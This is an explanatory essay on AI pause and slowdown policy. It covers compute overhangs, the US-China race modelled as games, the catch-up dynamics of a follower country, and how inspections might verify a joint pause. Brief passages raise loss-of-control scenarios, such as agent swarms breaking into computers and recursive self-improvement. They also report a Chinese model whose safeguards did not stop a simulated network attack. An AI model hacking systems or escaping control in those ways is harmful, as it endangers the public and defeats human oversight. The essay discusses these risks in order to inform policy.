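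Building at full speed can also concentrate power in the hands of whoever first controls a superintelligence, so fear of an overly powerful state is not enough reason to reject all regulation.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of compute or ideas that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. If governments banned companies from training models larger than today's for two years but left everything else alone, chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. If the total capacity of AI chips tripled each year, as it has recently, there would be nine times as much when the ban ended. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the same chips would also achieve nine times as much.

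When the pause ends, companies can therefore train a model with 81 times the effective compute of the previous one. Without the pause, they would have reached that level in several smaller steps. After each step, researchers could have studied the new model's faults, and businesses and governments could have adapted to it. Bostrom thinks the sudden advance could be riskier than steady progress. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could run a dangerous model on a home computer, and no government could control its use.

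The figure of 81 is probably too high. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, and they could not test new methods at full scale. The jump would also take them no further than they would have got by then without a pause, so the danger is that it would happen suddenly.

Supporters of a halt reply that an overhang can form only if chips or methods keep improving. If governments also froze the supply of chips, the jump in the example would be ninefold. If they stopped research into better methods too, there would be no jump. The ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want, as Bostrom himself describes it, covers both computing infrastructure and research on algorithms, and so does Scher and colleagues' draft. A national moratorium on data centres would deal with only part of the problem.

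The reply works, but it makes the objection about state power much stronger. A government needs few new powers to forbid very large training runs, but it must also control chip factories and scientific research to prevent an overhang. A less drastic remedy is to lift the limit gradually. If regulators let training runs triple in effective size every six months, companies would need two years to use up an 81-fold overhang, and testers could examine the models at each stage. That would work only if the regulator kept its authority after the pause officially ended.

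### Is full automation inevitable?

All of this assumes that governments can change when advanced AI arrives. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that governments have little control over the timing, because each invention depends on earlier ones and people make it soon after it becomes possible, whatever anyone decides. All three work at Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is the "full automation of all work", according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

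Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

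They then argue that full automation will outcompete tools that only assist people. A person has to be present to use a vacuum cleaner, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. If this is right, government efforts to steer companies towards technology that complements labour can succeed only for a while.

Governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning, which look like counterexamples. Barnett and colleagues reply that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but kept nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. They say cloning would take many decades to give a country any advantage, so a single generation without it is little evidence against their view.

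Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no individual inventor is indispensable, but much weaker evidence that laws cannot delay a technology. No government was trying to stop Hall or Héroult from making aluminium cheaply. The GPT-4 example even suggests that a government could delay AI by limiting compute, because if GPT-4 could not be built until enough compute was available, a limit would have delayed it further.

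Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can give it up altogether. That is enough for supporters of a pause, who want time. Mechanize's business also depends on human decisions affecting the date, because the company says it wants to hasten automation for its benefits, including cures that would greatly extend people's lives. Whether earlier automation is better depends on the losses and risks that Bostrom and Jones try to measure.

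### AI as a normal technology

Some opponents of a pause expect neither a sudden transformation nor much benefit from haste. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still consider normal technologies. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species with a will of its own.

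In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI could have very large effects. But they expect these effects to arrive slowly, because the pace depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in the models. A hospital that buys a better model, for example, still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who answers for mistakes.

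That weakens the case for full speed as well as the case for a pause. If hospitals need ten years to make good use of the models they already have, getting the next model a year sooner will save fewer lives than Bostrom's calculation implies. People would also have more time to notice and correct the harms of a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put resilience first, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology, by adding to problems such as inequality (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Their argument still leaves room for laws on present harms, including deepfakes and lost jobs, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship.

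The argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement. Hospitals and schools change slowly, which delays the effects of AI there, but AI companies have adopted their own tools very quickly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a sharp break. Even then, he does not expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly. That is plausible for jobs, but less reassuring about loss of control, since a swarm of agents that breaks into other computers does not depend on organisations changing how they work.

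### When slow adoption is best

Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue that slow adoption can be the best policy. In their model, every industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove very harmful. If it does, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes harm seem less likely, so a planner starts with the industries where harm would be smallest and adds others as confidence grows.

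In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot abandon it. The 20% estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. The planner should take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

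In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little. The result holds only when the possible damage is large, and the model leaves out medical gains, which are why Jones found such high risks acceptable.

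The model also assumes that people find out whether the technology is dangerous as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses it. This assumption favours waiting, but some harms may appear only through use, as when a school discovers what happens to pupils who write every essay with AI. Waiting would then teach people little, and it would be better to try the technology early in a few places where they could still reverse the decision. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case to later work.

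Without regulation, companies in the model adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, while leaving other companies free to use it. This would not require pausing development, since a laboratory could keep improving an AI model that power stations were not yet allowed to use. Gans finds that in many situations, making companies liable for harm works better than restricting them in advance. Liability works well when the maker of a faulty product can afford to compensate its customers, but it gives much less protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to sue it.

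## Does slowing down hand the lead to a rival country?

Politicians who oppose a slowdown most often give China as the reason. After Amodei called for slower development in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead of China, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Some Democrats agree. Rep. Liccardo wrote on his office's website that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century".

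This is the race objection, the argument that a country that slows down hands its advantage to a rival that does not. It combines four claims:

- The rival will keep going at full speed.
- The gap is small enough for the rival to close during the slowdown.
- Whoever is ahead gains a decisive advantage.
- A rival's lead would be worse than the extra risk of building AI in a hurry.

The objection that slowing down would hand the lead to a rival country holds only if all of its assumptions are true. One is that the rival is close behind. If the leading country were several years ahead, it could slow down for a year and still be ahead.

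### Why two countries might race

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan of Texas A&M University treats the choice as a game between a leading country and a follower, each of which can pause or advance. The table lists the leader's payoff first in each pair.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

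A country's payoff is the value it gets if there is no catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one, minus its costs. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4, with control split equally if both countries make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

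With these numbers, a country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer a joint pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma that AI companies also face.

The game changes if AI is more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% even when only one country advances, and Gan's other numbers stay the same. Advancing alone now yields 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a joint pause, and pausing alone yields 0.4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Neither country gains by breaking a joint pause, but neither wants to be the only one pausing. A country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, so the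 main problem is trust. In this example, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk from a single country advancing passes 34%.

At still higher risks the dilemma disappears, because each country does better by pausing whatever the other does. This would be true if, for example, the chance of catastrophe were 70% when one country advances and 80% when both do. Häggström thinks AI companies are in this position. Disagreements about the race are therefore often disagreements about how dangerous AI is.

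Racing also affects how careful developers are. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, precautions slow a team down, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability that depends on how many precautions the team skipped. If the teams know one another's abilities, the leader's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is

*s* = Δ/*e*

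Here Δ is the leader's advantage over the next team, measured relative to how far taking every precaution would set a team back. The enmity *e* is how much a team minds losing. It is 0 if a rival's safe victory is as good as its own and 1 if that victory is as bad as a disaster. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 and bitter rivals (*e* = 1) can raise its safety level only to 0.3 before a rival has reason to cut corners and overtake it. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams minded losing half as much, the leader could double its safety level and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

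Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's abilities, because teams that know the race is close take fewer precautions. This suggests that talk of a close race, and of how terrible losing would be, can make the race more dangerous. The result is not an argument against inspections that enforce an agreement, because their model doesn't include agreements.

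### Would China keep racing?

The American and Chinese governments have both expressed concern about AI while their companies keep building more powerful models, as the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But the two countries may have different goals. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If Chan is right, Beijing might give up less than Washington by accepting a limit on frontier models. However, China's military and security agencies also want AI for attack and defence, and Chinese companies have their own goals.

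Several Chinese commentators think the American call to slow down is meant to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi interviewed, said that American companies became nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Qi also pointed out that, in his September essay, Amodei asked for tighter chip export controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models.

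That last point is the strongest part of the charge, because Amodei's plan asks China to accept limits while the United States keeps denying it chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Ma's prediction that no company would slow down is less convincing now that Anthropic has voluntarily postponed its next training run.

In June, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a more detailed case in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They noted that Anthropic called for the option of a pause three days after filing confidentially to go public, and a little over a week after investors valued it at $965 billion. A reputation for safety helps it attract investors, and its evidence of danger also advertised its models. They also cited reports that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the US National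 Security Agency use its Mythos model in offensive cyber operations. The company's two limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect people in the United States.

A company can have a commercial motive for a warning that is also true, so the timing is weak evidence about the risk. The Fudan researchers' political argument is more important. "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities," they wrote, which is nearly what Johnson believes about China. If each government expects the other to continue, each has a reason to continue too.

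But Chinese sources do not reject cooperation. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher whom Qi also interviewed, said that no country can handle AI's challenges alone and called for coordination among major economies. In response to the slowdown debate, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised fear-mongering and confrontation and called for open, inclusive development. State-run media choose whom to quote, so these comments are better evidence of the official line than of what Beijing would accept in negotiations. They suggest that a plan to preserve American leadership would meet much more resistance in China than one that imposed the same limits on both countries.

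### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates from 2026 of the American lead over China in AI range from near parity to nine months. Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

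The gap looks larger when measured in months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind.

The two kinds of estimate can both be right because models improve quickly. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points in early 2026. Those 8 points are only about 5% of a leading model's score at the end of 2025, but the closed models took about four months to gain them.

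The choice of test also matters. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Chris McGuire called probably the most capable Chinese model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other front-end code, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot's own results had it ahead of Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

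British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers ran only a few evaluations, all of them in cybersecurity, but hacking is more relevant to national security than web design is.

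The gap between American and Chinese models appears to have widened since the summer. In late November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. On 8 December, no Chinese model was in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. The best, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In January the gap was only 4 points, but the two gaps are not directly comparable because the index now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. Better evidence is that, in little over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

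All these figures measure the gap when both countries are going as fast as they can. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the gap that matters for a slowdown is the one that would exist if American companies held back.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan's model is an attempt to answer that question. It measures capability on a scale from 0, when AI can do all machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader's capability is *F* and the follower's is *F*<sub>B</sub>, the follower's progress each month is

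d*F*<sub>B</sub>/d*t* = *a*<sub>B</sub> *e*<sup>*γt*</sup> × *φ*(*F*<sub>B</sub>)/*φ*(0) + *δ*(*F* − *F*<sub>B</sub>)

The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *a*<sub>B</sub>, grows at rate *γ* as the follower adds compute, and gets a further boost *φ* as better AI makes researchers more productive. The second part is diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month and stops when the follower catches up.

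Because of diffusion, catching up takes longer than the gap suggests. Suppose a follower is 50 steps behind. Its own research moves it one step a month, and copying closes 8% of the gap, another four steps. It keeps pace with a leader that moves five steps a month, so it is ten months behind. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. With its own research speed held constant, its catch-up time is

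*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap and *a* is the speed of its own research. That gives about 20 months, twice the original lead.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan took both numbers from the AI Futures Project. In the model, they can both be true only if about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. A follower that relies more on its own research catches up sooner, even if it starts equally far behind.

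| Follower six months behind | Share of progress from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 81% | 12.0 |
| Slower diffusion, more of its own research | 61% | 9.1 |
| Slower diffusion still | 41% | 7.6 |
| Keeps pace by its own research alone | 0% | 6.0 |
| Has as much compute as the leader | 0% | 4.4 |

Nobody has measured this share for China, so the size of the gap alone cannot show how long the United States could safely pause. Scher and colleagues' estimate of about six months would make sense if China relies mostly on its own research.

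A leader that slows down loses much less of its lead than one that stops. If the leader in the 50-step example moves four steps a month instead of five, the gap gradually shrinks to 37.5 steps and then stays there. If the leader later halted, the follower would still need about 17 months to catch up. The follower can overtake the leader only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower could through its own research alone.

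The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A safety rule that slowed American companies by 5% for a year would set them back by about 18 days, a small part of their lead of several months.

Some rules would reduce the American lead by more than that, because American companies increasingly use AI to develop AI. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from less than 1% to 26%. A rule that keeps the newest models out of research would therefore remove part of what may be widening the lead. The same restriction would also do the most to slow recursive self-improvement.

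### Export controls and open weights

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which slows Chinese developers' own research. These developers already have far less compute than their American rivals. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

In Gan's main scenario, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter gives the leader another month and a half before the follower catches up. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so slowing research that much would take a 44% cut in the follower's compute. Halving the rate of diffusion adds almost three months. Chip controls could gain more time than slower diffusion if China relied more on its own research than the scenario assumes, because they would then slow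 a larger part of its progress.

Tilmanr and Schaeffer say diffusion happens through smuggled chips, espionage, employees who return from American companies, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They would focus on distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to reduce. In *America First*, mtslive thinks Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models but also credits Chinese researchers with inventing techniques that American companies now use.

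If diffusion matters this much, slowing the leader also slows the follower. In the 50-step example, the follower moves five steps a month while the leader is advancing, but only one step a month by the time it has caught up with a leader that has stopped. This slowdown would not require China's agreement. Mtslive likewise expects a slower pace in American laboratories to hold back open models elsewhere. This reply considerably weakens the race objection, but it is less convincing for a rival that does most of its own research.

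Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Hsiao reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) that several prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. If an open Chinese model took the lead, American companies could use and study it immediately. Gan's model omits this because it assumes that diffusion stops when the follower overtakes. Losing the lead to an open model would therefore do less harm than Gan's model implies, provided the Chinese company kept publishing its weights.

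Open weights also spread dangerous abilities that export controls cannot take back. Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model, including people in countries that would never join an agreement. A slowdown in the United States would give defenders more time before the next such model arrived, but it would do nothing about Kimi K3.

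Controls on finished models have a more immediate drawback. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models from all customers, Americans included.

### When only one country slows down

A rule that makes American AI safer could still make the world less safe. Gan tests this by varying the leader's policy while the follower always races at full speed. The risk estimates build on the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month race.

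| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |

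Without a follower, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the limit on using new models would lower it to 68%. With a follower, both policies make things worse because they slow the leader most near the end, when its AI is already very capable. The follower then gets close while its own AI is also dangerous, and in Gan's scenario it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Fixed shares of compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

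This is a serious problem for two of the AI Futures Project's options, and possibly for Amodei's waiting period. But the results do not favour racing at full speed. If the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe, perhaps by a defensive intervention, a 12-month pause gives the lowest risk. Gan stresses that this condition is an assumption. If both countries carry on until they finish, every policy in the table leaves a risk of at least 86%.

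The follower's safety work can then matter more than who is ahead. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk after a 12-month American pause would fall from 94% to 62%, even if both countries finished. If it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk would fall to 47%. An American government worried about Chinese AI would therefore have a reason to share some safety research with China, though it would have to choose research that did little to help China build more capable models.

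### Why an agreement might not last

A joint pause avoids the danger of slowing down alone, provided each country can respond in time if the other cheats. Under Gan's payoffs, a country gets 2.5 by keeping the agreement. If it secretly resumes development, it gets 3.2 if nobody notices, but if inspectors catch it, the other country resumes too and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 32%.

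The inspectors have to find the secret programme before it catches up. If they make *m* findings a month on average and have *w* months, their chance of success is

1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>

At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to detect a programme that breaks the agreement. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later advances faster, leaving inspectors 8.6 months after one year of pausing and 5.7 months after two. They must work faster to keep the same chance of detection, which costs more. Under Gan's assumptions, the time available falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of pausing, and from then on the inspections cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

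| Change to the main example | Month until which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cannot start |
| Responding to a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

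Shared safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, so each country has more to lose by breaking it. Cheaper inspections help most and could make an agreement possible even with a follower that has as much compute as the leader.

Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control, so these months are not forecasts. The standard of a 32% chance of detection is also low, since a country that cheated would still go undetected 68% of the time. A cautious government might insist on much better odds before agreeing to pause.

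The dates are less useful than the general point that an agreement can become less stable even when neither country has moved ahead, because the chips that would make cheating quick are accumulating. The AI Futures Project's own plan has the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. If a treaty also froze the supply of AI chips, as Scher and colleagues' draft aims to do, the inspectors in Gan's model would still have their 12 months.

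Greater danger can make an agreement harder to keep. If governments believed the scenario's own estimate that racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than restart after catching its rival cheating. The rival would know this, so the threat of a restart would not deter it. In Gan's calculation, safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

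### What a lead is worth

The USCC, a US congressional commission, wrote in its March paper *Two Loops* (2026) that the competition over AI "will shape the global balance of power for decades". That may be true even if a few months' lead doesn't decide the outcome. If AI matters mainly through its use in factories and hospitals, which is the assumption behind the Chinese policy Chan describes, a country with slightly weaker models could still gain more by adopting them faster.

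A short lead matters more in areas where a country can use it at once. A country whose models found software flaws several months before anyone else's could break into its rivals' systems before they fixed the flaws. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes a leader that waits the full three years, but only temporarily. The leader has so much more compute that it still reaches the top of the scale first, about three and a half months after it restarts. Cheating would therefore decide the race only if the follower could do something lasting while it was ahead.

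The best argument that slowing down could hand the lead to a rival country rests on recursive self-improvement. It might turn a lead of a few months into one of several years, making the country in front impossible to catch. But the same process would leave that country very little time to check whether its AI was safe, and rushing to win a lead is likely to be more dangerous the more decisive that lead is.

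Whether to take that risk depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose slowing down cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15% but raises the chance that China leads, if there is no catastrophe, from 10% to 30%. If a future with an American lead is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, slowing down is better when a future with a Chinese lead is worth more than about 0.71. If the slowdown cut the chance of catastrophe to 5%, that threshold would fall to about 0.27, so a person could think a Chinese lead would be very bad and still want to slow down.

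Gan's game contains a similar judgement, that full control is worth four times as much as survival without it. If the two were worth the same and nothing else changed, each country would do better to pause even while its rival advanced. A government that expects to lose its independence for good if China leads may accept Gan's ratio or a higher one. If it expects only weaker exports and less influence for a time, it has much less reason to race.

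## Can rival countries check that both are slowing down?

In Gan's example, neither country would break a joint pause if it faced at least a 32% chance of getting caught. The chance of catching a violation depends on what inspectors have to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that under most nuclear agreements, each state declares its nuclear material and inspectors then check the declaration. An AI agreement could work the same way, but it would be harder to check. Instruments can detect radiation from uranium, whereas a chip training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

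### What inspectors would have to find

New chips are the easiest to track. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so inspectors at a few factories could record nearly all of them.

Existing chips are harder to track. Most can be traced through sales records, but smugglers have taken some into China. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, pointed out that the Chinese government may not know where the smuggled chips are either. It could then sincerely want an agreement and still be unable to prove that it had no secret stock. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

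A large data centre is hard to hide because it can use the output of a whole power plant, but small ones are easy to conceal. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would make owners declare any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips, which fit in a single equipment rack.

Training runs mostly happen in buildings that inspectors would already know about, but the same chips can also serve customers. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips are doing, and the owner would not want to show them its code.

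Research is the hardest to check, because a new training method may begin as an idea and a few small experiments.

An agreement therefore needs several kinds of check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into confirming that declared work follows the rules and confirming that there is no undeclared work, either on known chips or in a hidden data centre. Inspecting every declared site, however thoroughly, would not find a secret one. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were training, which even a perfect count would not show.

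### How Plan A would work

The most detailed design so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a fictional year-by-year account of what might happen if the US government took the group's advice. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to regulate AI jointly. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The two countries stop training new models for about six months while engineers set up the inspection equipment, then let AI improve up to a limit that they raise together.

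In 2035 the countries pause development at AI that matches the best human experts in almost every field, and they use that AI to work on safety. They resume development in 2040, though the pause could continue if the safety problems remained unsolved. Each country regulates its own companies, so there is no world regulator.

Plan A would slow the growth of AI's abilities much more than it would slow automation. In the story, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Everyone else lives on a dividend from the growth.

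Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the scenario, explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed sites that both could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of useful compute is in large data centres, which owners could declare. These are the group's own estimates, and no government has tried such a scheme.

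There would be two kinds of site. The first would run models for customers, keep their conversations private, and have slow connections between chips. Slow connections would make training a large model extremely inefficient, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a few chips can answer a question while exchanging little data with the rest. The second kind would be for research and training. These sites would publish almost everything they did and have inspectors from both countries, and perhaps from others such as Singapore and Switzerland.

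Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that the equipment would then add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap for an industry of this size, but the estimate leaves out the much larger losses from giving up trade secrets and slowing down.

The group puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. The host of a Lawfare podcast noted in August that the estimate had risen from 15% to 18% after the attack on Hugging Face. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, most likely because a regulator mistakenly approved a dangerous system. Inspections can't prevent that mistake, because they show what a company is doing but somebody still has to judge whether it is safe.

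### Undoing progress if the deal fails

If a long agreement collapsed, the data centres built during it would speed up the race that followed. Kokotajlo's rough rule is that ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast. A hundred times as much would cut a year of research to about five weeks.

Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centres, leaving only those built before the deal. One method is a kill switch like the one Buterin proposed, except that the rival country would regularly send the codes the chips need to keep working.

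In case someone found a way around the switches, the countries could also build data centres near each other's borders, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's sites, though the owners would probably destroy their chips first. Kokotajlo hopes that seizing the sites would be less likely to start a war than firing missiles at data centres in Virginia.

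A country that used the switch to destroy its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, and by then much of its economy would depend on them. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, argues that this makes the threat less credible than nuclear retaliation. Kokotajlo replies that the switch is meant to hurt the country that uses it, because nobody should destroy data centres over a tariff dispute. But he accepts that if the danger seemed moderate, a country might race ahead in the belief that its rival wouldn't use the switch.

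Davidson would instead limit the supply of chips and let software improve. If such an agreement failed, the countries would need years to build more data centres, which would leave time to negotiate again. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative. His main reservation is that algorithms, unlike chips, cannot be destroyed once people know them.

### Ways to check a data centre

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, which they define as using thousands of chips for several months.

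| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records what it has run | Some features are common, but nobody has solved the security problems |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development, could fit existing chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place | Needs development, could fit existing chips |
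| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations through protected channels | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Already in use |

Suppose a data centre's power use implies 100 units of computing in a month, but its owner's records cover only 80. Inspectors would ask about the other 20. They could also test the records by rerunning randomly chosen parts of a training run on a computer they trusted and comparing the results. If 5% of the record were false and they reran 50 parts, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one false part. But a cheat could design code and data to pass such a test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting these tricks as an open problem.

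Several weak detection methods can be fairly strong together. If three independent methods each had a 20% chance of detecting a violation, their combined chance would be 49%, well above the 32% in Gan's example. But some methods could fail together. A secret project with a small and loyal staff might escape both whistleblowers and interviews.

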